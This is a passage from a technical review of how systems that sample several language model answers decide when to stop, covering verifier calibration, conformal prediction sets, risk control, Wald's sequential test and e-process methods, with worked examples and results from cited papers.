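Iyengar tested the condition with the eight language model judges described earlier, choosing one at random for each call. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 1.052 and that of correct answers by 1.026, so the condition held over all answers together. This is probably because the judges' mistakes overlap, since a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling barely moved, and the success rate changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

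GPQA's science questions had fewer wrong answers that most of the judges accepted, and on these questions nine calls cut the accept rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the rate for correct answers by 7%. Success rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates per question and by 4.8 points with 64. A forecast based on accept rates pooled over all questions was too high, at 10.0 points with 64 candidates, because it ignored how the judges' accept rates vary with difficulty. A forecast that used each question's own rates gave 4.6 points.

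These gains don't account for the compute that the judge calls use. When a judge call takes as much compute as a new candidate, always making nine calls fell 3.8 points short of the best split of the budget on GPQA, and always making one fell 2.6 points short. On MATH-500, one call was almost optimal.

### Where overconfidence comes from

Some systems skip the separate verifier and use the generator's confidence in its own answer as the score. Training can distort this confidence. Developers commonly train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers, so a wrong answer gets the same reward whether the model's confidence in it is high or low.

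In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics. Its average confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave its own words, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49% to 60% and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. But a measure that counts only the score ranges where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

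The result was different when the model had to write its confidence as a number. Both calibration measures then improved with training, but AUC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance. That is probably the worse outcome for stopping, because no threshold can work well on a score that barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

Separate verifiers become overconfident when the generator or the task changes. Developers often read a process reward model's score as the probability that the generator will go on to a correct answer. This probability depends on the generator, but the reward model has no information about the generator. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found that such scores were usually too high, especially for weaker generators and for competition problems harder than those in the verifier's training data.

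This matters most for rules that use the score to set the number of draws. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the number needed to get at least one correct answer with probability C is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

If a verifier estimates p at 0.5, the budget for C = 0.99 is 7 draws. If p is really 0.1, 7 draws contain a correct answer only 52% of the time, and reaching 0.99 takes 44. Setting a budget therefore requires a verifier that is calibrated across the whole scale, not only at the top. Ranking candidates doesn't require calibration, because stretching or squeezing the scale leaves their order unchanged.

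### Repairs, and whether anyone tried stopping with them

Park and colleagues recalibrate the reward model by replacing its last layer. They have the generator finish each partial solution many times and record how often it reaches the correct answer. The new layer learns to predict percentiles of this success rate, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th. The system uses a low percentile in the budget formula, because an average estimate would give too few draws to every question whose true p lies below it. Since the training data contain a separate success rate for each partial solution, this method comes closer than most to calibration on individual questions.

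In tests on mathematics, the repair reduced calibration error, and the adaptive budgets saved compute while maintaining accuracy. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) replaces the fixed percentiles with a continuous curve that can't put a higher percentile below a lower one, such as the 90th below the 80th. This improved calibration further for reward models that already ranked answers well, and accuracy under adaptive budgets was generally better than with unrepaired scores. Both papers tested how many candidates to draw, not whether to stop at a particular one. A correct budget makes it likely that a right answer is among the candidates, but the verifier still has to pick it.

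Another repair is to reward calibrated confidence during training. A method called RLCR subtracts (q − a)² from the reward, where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This penalty is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is smallest when q equals the true probability that the answer is correct. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1.

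In tests by Ma, Wen and colleagues, RLCR cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.372 to 0.139, but its average accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 60.4% for training on correctness without a stated confidence. Their method, DCPO, rewards the answer and the confidence separately so that calibrating confidence doesn't interfere with learning to solve problems. It reached an ECE of 0.128 with 60.8% accuracy.

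In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) got a less favorable result for DCPO. On seven mathematics test sets, its ECE was 0.217, no better than the 0.199 from training on correctness alone. They also found that RLCR's ECE on programming problems was about three times as high after training on mathematics (0.228) as after training on programming (0.075). Its ECE on mathematics problems hardly differed between the two kinds of training.

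They also point out that models that write their confidence as a number use only a few values, which gives a developer few thresholds to choose from. On programming problems, DCPO offered 10 thresholds, and half of all answers received the highest confidence value, so no threshold could accept fewer than half of them. Their alternative, CREDO, reserves two tokens in the vocabulary, takes the relative probability of the first as the confidence, and trains it directly on squared error. It offered 932 thresholds on the same problems. On mathematics, its ECE was 0.094 in one training run, and 0.117 on average when it had been trained on programming.

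CREDO's training target mixes whether the answer was correct with how often the model solves that question. This steadies the training but pulls scores toward the question's average. With an equal mix and eight answers per question, an answer with a 90% chance of being right, on a question the model solves 20% of the time, should score about 0.59. On hard questions this distortion errs on the side of caution, though a strict system would have to draw extra answers. Fan and colleagues tested whether a model can decline to answer when its confidence is low. The most confident half of CREDO's mathematics answers were 98.6% correct, compared with 95.8% for DCPO. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Ma, Wen and colleagues tested drawing answers repeatedly and stopping at the first confident one.

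Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, did. Their training needs no correct answers:

1. The model answers each training question many times.
2. After each answer, a prompt asks whether it is correct, and the probability of "Yes" becomes its initial confidence.
3. Each distinct answer gets a target, equal to its share of the total confidence over all the attempts.
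4. The model learns to give this target as its confidence after a single attempt, while also training on its high-confidence solutions.

They then drew answers one at a time and stopped at the first whose confidence reached a threshold, set so that each method averaged 16 draws. On Object Counting, a task the training didn't include, the results were:

| Model | ECE before and after training | AUC before and after | Accuracy when stopping on untrained and trained confidence |
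|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.279, 0.097 | 0.54, 0.59 | 76.8%, 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.724, 0.058 | 0.68, 0.81 | 80.8%, 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.473, 0.046 | 0.50, 0.68 | 64.8%, 70.8% |

The large gain came from the model whose untrained confidence was no better than chance at ranking answers. In the other eight combinations of model and task, training the confidence added 0.6 points or less. Stopping and a confidence-weighted vote had identical accuracy in eight of the nine combinations. This is surprising because the two rules choose answers differently, so the small differences deserve little weight.

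The design of the test explains much of this. Because the researchers adjusted each threshold to reach the same average number of draws, only the order of the confidences mattered. A repair that turned every 0.99 into an accurate 0.6 without changing the order would not have affected the result, however much it lowered the ECE. The same repair would matter to a developer who has no labeled questions for tuning and sets the threshold at 0.9 because 0.9 is supposed to mean a 90% chance of being right. A test of that use would count how many of the answers accepted at 0.9 were right, with one stop per question.

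## How can conformal calibration say when enough answers have been sampled?

A developer with labeled questions can set a stopping threshold without assuming that the verifier's scores are calibrated. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the threshold from the scores that correct answers get on those questions. The drawback is that the system returns a set of answers instead of one, but the set is guaranteed to contain a correct answer with a probability the developer chooses.

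### Prediction sets for a classifier

The method is simplest for a classifier, a model that gives a probability to every label on a fixed list. Suppose a classifier labels photographs as dog, wolf, fox or cat. *TorchCP* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps of the most common version, split conformal prediction. The developer holds back a calibration set of, say, 99 labeled photographs that the model was not trained on. Each photograph gets a value equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave its true label, so a high value means that the model did badly. To build sets of labels that contain the true label 90% of the time, the developer sorts the 99 values and takes the 90th smallest. If that value is 0.85, the set for a new photograph contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A photograph that the model rates as 55% dog, 30% wolf, 10% fox and 5% cat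 gets the set {dog, wolf}.

This works because, if the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its value is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true label is in the set. An inaccurate model produces high values, which lead to a loose threshold and large sets, but the sets still contain the true label 90% of the time.

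The argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new case together with the calibration cases would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. It fails if a developer calibrates on school-level problems and users then submit competition problems.

A classifier can check every possible label, but a language model can write too many different texts to list. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of any one wording doesn't measure how likely the answer is. The system can only sample answers and examine them, so the developer has to calibrate how long it keeps sampling.

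### Three thresholds for one set

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) worked out how to do this in *Conformal Language Modeling*. Their system builds a set as follows:

1. Draw a candidate.
2. Reject it if its quality score is below a first threshold.
3. Reject it if it is too similar to a candidate already in the set, as judged by a second threshold.
4. Otherwise add it to the set and score the set as a whole. Stop if this score reaches a third threshold, and draw again if not, up to a cap.

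In their experiments, the quality score is the generator's probability for the text, adjusted for length, but any verifier's score could replace it. They tried several ways to score the set. One counts the draws, so every question gets the same number, which would be enough if all questions were equally hard. Another takes the highest quality score in the set. This is a first-accept rule, except that the system returns everything it has kept. A third adds up the quality scores.

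Huang and colleagues give an example of the sum. The question, from the trivia collection TriviaQA, asks which famous novel had the sequels *Men Against the Sea* and *Pitcairn's Island*. The system drew these answers and stopped after the fifth, when the total passed the threshold:

| Draw | Answer | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mutiny On The Bounty | 0.535 | Yes |
| 2 | Treasure Island | 0.509 | No |
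| 3 | Treasure Island | 0.509 | No |
| 4 | Mutiny on the Bounty | 0.189 | Yes |
| 5 | Robinson Crusoe | 0.138 | No |

The first draw was already correct, so the last four wasted compute. This couldn't have been determined from the scores, because *Treasure Island* scored almost as high as the correct answer. The set also contains *Treasure Island* twice, and the repeat counted toward stopping as much as a new answer would have. A stricter similarity threshold would have removed the repeat.

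### Two probabilities in one guarantee

To calibrate the thresholds, the developer needs a check that marks each answer to a labeled question as acceptable or not. Let ε be the tolerated failure rate, where a failure is a set with no acceptable answer, and let δ be the tolerated risk that calibration goes wrong. Quach and colleagues guarantee that

P( P(the set contains an acceptable answer | calibration set) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

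Once the developer has fixed the thresholds, the inner probability is the share of future questions for which the set will contain an acceptable answer. The outer probability covers the luck of the draw in the calibration set, since a developer could happen to hold back unusually easy questions and choose thresholds that are too loose. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at most 5 developers in 100 would end up with thresholds whose sets contain an acceptable answer for fewer than 90% of new questions.

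The guarantee of split conformal prediction has only one probability, here 90%, which is averaged over calibration sets as well as new cases. With 99 calibration photographs, one developer could easily get prediction sets that contain the right answer 87% of the time and another 93%, and neither would know their own rate.

Both guarantees concern whatever the check accepts. Quach and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the check is too strict, since a set that passes it also passes the true standard. A check that is too lenient undermines the guarantee. In one example, the generator writes reports on chest X-rays, and an automatic labeler compares each report with a radiologist's on 14 findings. The radiologist described likely scarring at the top of both lungs and the base of the left one. The labeler accepted a report that mentioned only the top of the right lung, because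 its labels don't distinguish left from right.

### Choosing the thresholds with Learn then Test

Quach and colleagues choose the three thresholds with a general procedure from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). The developer lists candidate settings of the three thresholds and runs each setting on the calibration questions. The null hypothesis for each setting is that its true failure rate exceeds ε, and the developer may use the setting only if a test on the calibration data rejects that hypothesis.

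The evidence against the hypothesis is a p-value. If a setting fails on k of n calibration questions, the p-value is the probability that a setting with a true failure rate of exactly ε would fail on k or fewer:

p = P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ k)

A single setting tested on 500 calibration questions, with a tolerated failure rate of 10% and a test level of 5%, passes if it fails on at most 38 questions, or 7.6%. A setting with a true failure rate of exactly 10% would average 50 failures. Its chance of 38 or fewer failures is 0.039, which is below the 0.05 test level, but its chance of 39 or fewer is 0.055, which is above it.

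The gap between 7.6% and 10% is due to limited data. A setting with a true failure rate of 8% meets the requirement but would pass this test only about 41% of the time. With 100 questions, the limit drops to 4 failures, and with fewer than 29, even a setting that never failed couldn't pass. The binomial formula also assumes that the calibration questions are independent draws from one source, a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability.

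Testing many settings also raises the chance that an unsafe one passes. If ten settings were all slightly unsafe and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed at the 5% level would be about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the test level by the number of settings. With ten settings, each must pass at the 0.5% level, which allows 33 failures out of 500. Three thresholds with 20 possible values each make 8,000 settings, which lowers the limit to 22 failures, so the correction would reject many good settings.

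Fixed sequence testing avoids this loss. The developer orders the settings from most to least likely to be safe, without looking at the data used for the tests, then tests each one at the full 5% level and stops at the first that doesn't pass. An unsafe setting can be approved only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Every setting keeps the limit of 38 failures, but a poor order can end the testing before it reaches the useful settings. Quach and colleagues use part of the calibration data to find a good order and the rest for the tests.

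The guarantee holds simultaneously for every setting that passes, so the developer can pick any of them, even after comparing them on the same data. Quach and colleagues pick the one that best combines small sets with a low share of excess draws, which they define as draws made after the first acceptable answer. In the trivia example, that share is four fifths. If no setting passes, the procedure returns nothing.

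### What the first experiments found

The original experiments used models that are now very old, with a cap of 20 draws:

| Task | Generator | An answer is acceptable if |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | An image model joined to GPT-2 small | The labeler finds the same 14 results as in the radiologist's report |
| News summaries | T5-XL, 3 billion parameters | Its wording overlaps enough with a human summary |
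| TriviaQA questions | LLaMA-13B | It matches a reference answer exactly |

Quach and colleagues repeated the calibration 100 times on random splits of the data, with δ at 0.05. The average failure rate never exceeded the target and was usually close to it. On TriviaQA, the highest-score and sum rules produced sets less than half the size of those from a fixed number of draws, averaged over the failure rates they could reach. On the two tasks with longer texts, the fixed-number rule gave sets of similar size. The highest-score rule clearly had the fewest excess draws. Removing duplicates from the fixed-number rule's sets shrank them about as much as the other rules did, but didn't save draws.

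These averages cover only the targets that the models could reach, and some of those targets were modest. The paper's X-ray examples use a tolerated failure rate of 70%, so the guarantee is that at least 30% of the sets contain an acceptable report.

### One response, or none

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson et al., June 2026) replaces the set with a single response. A language model rates how likely each claim in a response is to be true, given that the earlier claims are true, and the response's score is the product of these ratings. The method samples from the generator's distribution restricted to responses that score at least τ, which is the "posterior" in the title.

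On some questions, the generator may never produce a response that reaches τ, so the method adds a fixed probability (10% in the main experiments) of returning "I don't know", which always passes. One way to sample from the resulting distribution is to draw until a response reaches τ, with a 10% chance at each draw of ending the search without an answer. If half of the generator's responses reach τ, the system answers 82% of the time. If 1% do, it answers 8% of the time, and the search takes about nine draws on average.

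To calibrate τ, the developer draws 20 responses to each calibration question and marks a response as wrong if it contains any false claim. Each response has a weight of 0.9/20, or 0.045, and "I don't know" has a weight of 0.1. If 10 of the 20 responses reach τ and 2 of those are wrong, the risk on that question is 0.09/0.55, or 16%. A higher τ that removed one of the correct responses would raise the risk to 18%. Because a higher threshold can raise the risk in this way, the method assigns each τ the highest risk at that threshold or any stricter one. It then picks the lowest τ at which the average risk is within the target, counting one extra question as a certain failure to allow for the new question.

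The guarantee requires exchangeable questions and correct labels. It holds even if the scores are inaccurate or badly calibrated, though the system then declines more often. Like the guarantee of split conformal prediction, it holds on average over calibration sets, questions and responses, so it has no separate δ. It applies exactly only when the system picks from a batch of 20 responses drawn for the new question. For a system that draws until a response passes, the proof holds only in the limit of very large batches. Emmenegger and colleagues tested such a system with a limit of 50 attempts and counted every search that reached the limit without a passing response as a false answer. The system still met the target when each draw had a 10% or 20% chance of being "I don't know", but it missed strict targets when that chance was much smaller.

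The experiments used 682 short biographies and the 500 problems of MATH-500. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the responses, GPT-4o scored them and GPT-5.4 supplied the labels. The baseline was an earlier conformal method that deletes doubtful claims from a finished response. Both methods met their targets for the share of responses without a false claim. In mathematics, once the target reached 60%, the earlier method's deletions often left a solution without its final answer. The new method lost far fewer complete solutions, and the solutions it returned were complete more often as the target rose.

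The results for biographies were less clear. When the new method produced a biography, a language model judge rated it more complete and helpful than the shortened one, but the judge preferred the shortened biographies once refusals counted too. The biographies the new method produced were also slightly more likely to contain a false claim.

"I don't know" counts as correct under the guarantee, so a system that declined 60% of questions, answered 30% correctly and got 10% wrong would meet a 90% target, although a quarter of the answers it gave would be wrong. A user who sees only those answers needs a guarantee on the error rate among them.

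### An acceptable answer somewhere in the set

The guarantee for sets doesn't identify which answers are acceptable. In the trivia example, a user who picked one of the five at random would be wrong 60% of the time, and a system that returned the highest-scoring member would have no guarantee that its answer was acceptable. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, a 2026 paper on systems that must answer or abstain, also objects that a set may contain unreliable candidates and is less useful when the system has to return one answer.

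A set of answers is most useful when someone can choose from it. A radiologist with the X-ray can pick the right report out of three more easily than write one. But a person who doesn't know the novel in question can't choose between *Mutiny on the Bounty* and *Treasure Island*. Quach and colleagues partly address this problem with a second calibration, which highlights individual sentences in the set. On a chosen share of questions, every highlighted sentence is correct. In a difficult X-ray example, the procedure highlighted nothing.

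### An average over questions

Both methods control the failure rate over all questions together. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and the sets fail on 2% of them, while 20% are hard and the sets fail on 40%. The overall failure rate is 9.6%, within a 10% target, but a user who asks only hard questions gets an acceptable answer 60% of the time. Quach and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold for a particular type of input. A developer who can recognize the types in advance can calibrate each one separately, but needs several hundred labeled questions for each.

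The guarantee also does not carry over when the questions change. Quach and colleagues exclude any shift between calibration and use, as well as conversations, where each prompt depends on the previous one. Replacing the generator requires a new calibration too, as it does for any verifier threshold.

### When no draw is acceptable

Even the loosest setting, which keeps every candidate up to the cap, fails on a question if none of the candidates is acceptable. In the worked example, no setting can pass if more than 38 of the 500 questions have no acceptable answer in 20 draws. A higher cap helps only on questions the generator can sometimes answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solved 44 of the 128 mathematics problems mentioned earlier, so the failure rate on that set would stay near 34% or above at any practical cap.

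*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this floor, the lowest achievable failure rate, before calibrating. If 60 of 500 calibration questions have no acceptable answer among the sampled answers, the estimate is 60/501, or 12.0%. The paper's rule for choosing the threshold also counts the new question as a failure, so the lowest target the rule can meet is 61/501, or 12.2%.

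*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) instead limits the guarantee to questions where the draws include a match for the reference answer, so the success rate across all questions can be lower than the guaranteed rate. For example, if the draws include a match on 80% of questions and the sets contain it on 90% of those, the overall success rate is 72%. The user also can't tell which questions are in the 80%.

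Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) take a third approach in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*. They point out that developers often want 90% coverage from a model that finds the right answer within a few draws only 60 to 70% of the time. Their sets can therefore include an entry called "everything else", which stands for all the answers the generator hasn't produced. A set with this entry always contains the right answer, so any coverage target is achievable, but the user learns little from it. They aim to include this entry as rarely as possible for a given number of draws.

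This leads to a different stopping rule, based on the "missing mass", the probability that the right answer isn't among those drawn so far. Each draw lowers it by less than the one before, and the system stops when one more draw is estimated to lower it too little. A standard method, Good-Turing, estimates the missing mass as the share of draws whose answer has appeared exactly once. If ten draws on the kennel problem gave 147 seven times and three other answers once each, the estimate would be 30%.

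Noorani and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal if the generator produces each answer with a probability equal to that answer's chance of being right, but real generators don't meet this condition. If a generator gave the wrong answer of 56 kilograms ten times in a row, the estimated missing mass would be zero, and the system would stop without having seen the right answer. The calibration step still keeps the guarantee valid, but it does so by adding "everything else" to more sets. In tests with two language models on three tasks, the method added "everything else" less often than earlier conformal methods with the same number of draws.

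## What can be guaranteed when a system stops on a single answer?

A system that returns a single answer needs a separate bound on its mistakes, because the guarantee for prediction sets doesn't cover it. Researchers use "risk" and "error rate" for several different quantities.

### Three error rates from one set of counts

Suppose a system handles 1,000 questions. On each one, it either stops on an answer or gives up. A researcher then lets the model use its full budget on every question, to see what would have happened without early stopping:

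| What the system did | Questions | Correct with the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped on a correct answer | 540 | 510 |
| Stopped on a wrong answer | 60 | 25 |
| Gave up | 400 | 55 |
| Total | 1,000 | 590 |

The system stopped on a wrong answer on 60 of the 1,000 questions, or 6%. Among the 600 answers it accepted, the error rate was 10%. It also lost 80 questions, or 8%, that it would have answered correctly with the full budget. Accuracy fell by only 5 points, from 59% to 54%, because on 30 other questions the system stopped on a correct answer that the model would later have abandoned. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) bounds the rate of lost questions.

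A system can keep the first figure low by giving up often, as with the "I don't know" responses in the previous section. The share of lost questions leaves out 35 of the 60 wrong answers in the table, because the system would also have answered those questions wrong with the full budget.

### Risk control with two thresholds

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) bounds the share of all questions on which a system wrongly stops. The system monitors one chain of reasoning instead of drawing separate candidates. At each paragraph break, it makes the model state a provisional answer and measures the model's confidence in it, for example from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's words. If the confidence reaches an upper threshold, the system stops and returns the answer.

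A lower threshold makes the system give up on questions that the model is unlikely to solve. A fixed lower threshold would work only if confidence fell, so Wang and colleagues use one that rises as the chain gets longer. After w tokens of a budget of B, it is

l + (u − l) / (1 + e^(−c(w − sB)))

where l and u are its lowest and highest values, c sets how steeply it rises, and s sets when. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, l = 0, u = 0.9, c = 0.001 and s = 0.5, the threshold is 0.07 after 2,500 tokens, 0.45 after 5,000 and 0.83 after 7,500. If the model's confidence stays at 0.3, the system gives up after about 4,300 tokens.

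Risk control assigns each question a loss between 0 and 1 and limits the average loss. For the upper threshold, the loss is 1 if the system stops there with a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, so the average in the example is 6%. For the lower threshold, the loss is the share of the remaining provisional answers that would have been correct. If ten remain and only the last would have been correct, the loss is 0.1, even though the system would have solved the question with its full budget. If every abandoned question were like this, a 5% limit on the average loss would let the system give up on half of all questions. This limit is therefore much weaker than a 5% limit on the share of questions that the system abandons but would have solved.

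A threshold can look safe on a few labeled questions by luck, so Wang and colleagues add a margin to the measured average before comparing it with the target:

√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Here n is the number of labeled questions and δ is the tolerated risk that the calibration goes wrong. With δ = 0.05 and 50 questions, the margin is 17 points, so a target of 20% allows one wrong stop in the 50, and no threshold can meet a target of 10%. With 500 questions, the margin is 5.5 points, and a 10% target allows 22 wrong stops. The binomial test described earlier allows 38, but it works only for losses of 0 or 1, whereas this margin also works for fractional losses. Among the settings that pass, the method picks the one that wastes the least budget. Waste is the part of the budget spent after the first correct provisional answer for the upper threshold, and the part spent on wrong provisional answers for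 the lower threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested the margin with the open model Qwen3-8B on 1,011 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. They set the thresholds on 50 problems, measured the losses on other problems, and repeated this for 40 random splits. The average loss stayed below the target with the margin, but many splits exceeded the target without it, especially for the lower threshold.

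The savings are reported as curves of accuracy against tokens, with no overall percentage. They depend heavily on how many of the questions the model can solve. In a mix with three solvable questions for every unsolvable one, the upper threshold produced most of the savings. When at least half the questions were unsolvable, the upper threshold alone saved little, because many chains never reached it and ran to the end of the budget. Adding the lower threshold in those mixes reduced token use at similar accuracy.

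Giving up only removes answers, so it can't increase the share of all questions on which the system accepts a wrong answer. But it can raise the error rate among accepted answers. If a badly set lower threshold removed half of the 540 correct answers in the example and only 6 of the 60 wrong ones, accepted wrong answers would fall from 6% to 5.4% of all questions, but the error rate among accepted answers would rise from 10% to 17%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect it only if conditions change drastically after calibration.

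### Predicting the full-length answer

*Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier design, instead bounds disagreement with the answer the model would give after using its full budget. It uses linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations. One probe predicts whether the current answer is correct, and another predicts whether it matches the full-budget answer. The system stops when the prediction passes a threshold, which the developer sets with Learn then Test, the procedure behind the conformal sets in the previous section.

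In one example, the model first reached the correct answer, 63, at step 38 of 48. The matching probe's score was 0.72 at that point, fell to 0.48 while the model rechecked its work, and rose to 0.99 when the model reached 63 again at step 41.

Wu and colleagues split 1,000 mathematics and science questions from s1K-1.1 into 500 for training the probes, 450 for calibrating the threshold and 50 for testing. On the test questions, the method used up to 60% fewer reasoning tokens with little loss of accuracy for three open models of 32 to 70 billion parameters. On three other benchmarks, tried with one of the models, it saved at most 20%. The matching probe was better calibrated than the correctness probe, which was overconfident, and it needs no correct answers for training. However, its guarantee is weaker for the user, because stopping on a wrong answer counts as a success if the model would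 have given the same answer at the end.

### Wald's test for repeated verifier calls

Wald's sequential test applies to a different situation, in which the system has one candidate and can call the verifier on it repeatedly. Suppose each call accepts a correct candidate with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.2, and the verdicts are independent. An acceptance is then 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as probable if the candidate is correct, and a rejection is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 times as probable. Independent probabilities multiply, so after a acceptances and r rejections the evidence for a correct candidate, known as the likelihood ratio, is

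4^(a − r)

Suppose the system accepts the candidate once this ratio reaches 20. The ratio is 16 when acceptances outnumber rejections by two and 64 when they outnumber them by three, so the system needs a margin of three.

The choice of 20 limits false acceptances to one in 20. Any sequence of verdicts that ends in acceptance has a ratio of at least 20, so it is at least 20 times as probable for a correct candidate as for a wrong one. Adding up all such sequences gives

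P(accept | correct) ≥ 20 × P(accept | wrong)

The left side can't exceed 1, so the system accepts a wrong candidate at most 5% of the time. The real limit is lower here, 1/64, because the ratio jumps from 16 to 64.

The system also needs a rule for discarding a candidate. If it discards one when rejections outnumber approvals by three, it accepts a wrong candidate with probability 1/65, or 1.5%, and discards a correct one with the same probability. This takes 4.8 calls on average, whereas a majority vote over a fixed number of calls needs 11 to get the error below 1.5%. The sequential test makes fewer calls because it stops early when the first few verdicts agree.

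This limits the false accept rate for one candidate. The error rate among accepted answers also depends on the generator. Passing the test multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by 64, so 88% of accepted answers are correct if one candidate in ten is correct, but only 39% are if one in 100 is. The chance of a false acceptance also grows with the number of candidates tested. On a question that the generator can't solve, a system that tests up to 100 candidates this way will return a wrong answer 79% of the time.

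### Evidence that allows constant checking

Wald's bound holds even though the system checks the evidence after every call. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a test designed for a fixed number of observations doesn't have this guarantee. If a wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing each check and the checks are independent, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 checks. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) prove that such a rule will eventually accept a wrong answer if the checks continue and the chance of passing each check doesn't shrink too fast.

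E-processes extend Wald's idea to observations that depend on one another. An e-process works like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on each new observation. If the hypothesis under test is true, the expected amount after the next bet, given everything seen so far, is no more than the current amount. Wald's ratio behaves this way when the candidate is wrong, because the expected multiplier is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 1.

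Ville's inequality then states that, if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the gambler's money E ever reaches 1/α is at most α:

P(E reaches 1/α at any time) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 1/α. The expected final amount is still at most 1, so the probability of reaching 1/α is at most α. A higher probability would by itself push the expectation above 1. The system can therefore check after every observation and use earlier results to decide what to check next.

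Multipliers that meet the condition are hard to find. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) learns them from labeled runs of an agent working through a task step by step. Its test detects runs that are likely to fail and limits how often it abandons one that would have succeeded. Because the learned ratio is only an estimate, Ville's threshold of 1/α may not enforce this limit. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, a variant of that threshold with a limit of 40% abandoned 41% of the successful runs. A threshold set from separate labeled runs abandoned 31% of them and caught 78% of the failing ones.

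Cho and Sun compare each new score with a pool of high-scoring wrong answers instead of learning a ratio. If 4 of 99 wrong answers score at least as high as the new candidate, its p-value is (1 + 4)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. One valid way to turn a p-value into a multiplier is 1/(2√p), which gives 2.2 here. Four such scores in a row multiply to 25, which passes a threshold of 20. The threshold limits the chance of returning anything on a question that the system can't reliably solve, provided that scores on such questions run no higher than those in the pool. The bound doesn't cover returning a wrong answer to a solvable question, because the evidence comes from several candidates and the system returns only the latest.

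A limit on the share of unsolvable questions a system answers doesn't bound the error rate among its returned answers. Suppose half of 1,000 questions are unsolvable, the limit is 10%, and the system returns an answer on 40% of the solvable ones. Up to 50 of the 250 returned answers, or 20%, can then be for unsolvable questions.

*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) bounds the share of all runs in which the first accepted answer is wrong. The bound holds however the generator uses the verifier's feedback, even if it exploits the verifier's weaknesses, but the developer needs labeled past runs from the same source. In each round, the method compares the new candidate with the wrong candidates from that round of past runs. A fitted model rates how closely each candidate's scores resemble those of a correct answer. The evidence is the new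 candidate's share of the total rating, multiplied by the number of candidates compared, including the new one. With 99 past candidates and a share of one quarter, the evidence is 100 × 1/4 = 25. If the new candidate is also wrong, its expected share is 1/100, so the expected evidence is 1.

Each round tests a different candidate, so the method has to divide the error target among the rounds. With 50 rounds and a 10% target, an equal split requires evidence of 500 to accept a first candidate. That is very strict, so the method uses a second set of labeled runs to find how far it can relax the requirement. In a simulation where high scores gradually stopped indicating correct answers, Hegazy and colleagues used 100 runs for the comparison and 500 to relax the requirement. With a 10% target, the first accepted answer was wrong in 8.2% of runs. Runs that accept nothing count as having no error,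 so if a system accepted an answer in only half its runs, the same 8.2% would mean that 16.4% of accepted answers were wrong.

### An e-process without a calibration set

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, October 2026) uses no labeled questions. Its method, CES, also asks for provisional answers during a chain of reasoning. The method's main signal is stability, which is how many times in a row the model has given the same answer, capped at eight and scaled to between 0 and 1.

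One e-process grows when stability exceeds its own slow-moving average. If stability is 0.4 above the average and half the e-process's value is staked, that value is multiplied by 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. After thirteen such steps it exceeds 10, the threshold for α = 0.1, and the system returns the current answer. A second e-process grows when stability falls, and the system gives up if that one grows large enough.

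Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm, which here means that the evidence reaches the threshold although stability has no tendency to rise above its average. A model that settles on a wrong answer, such as 56 kilograms in the kennel problem, also produces a real rise in stability. The hypothesis of no rise is then false, so the bound doesn't limit the chance of stopping on that answer.

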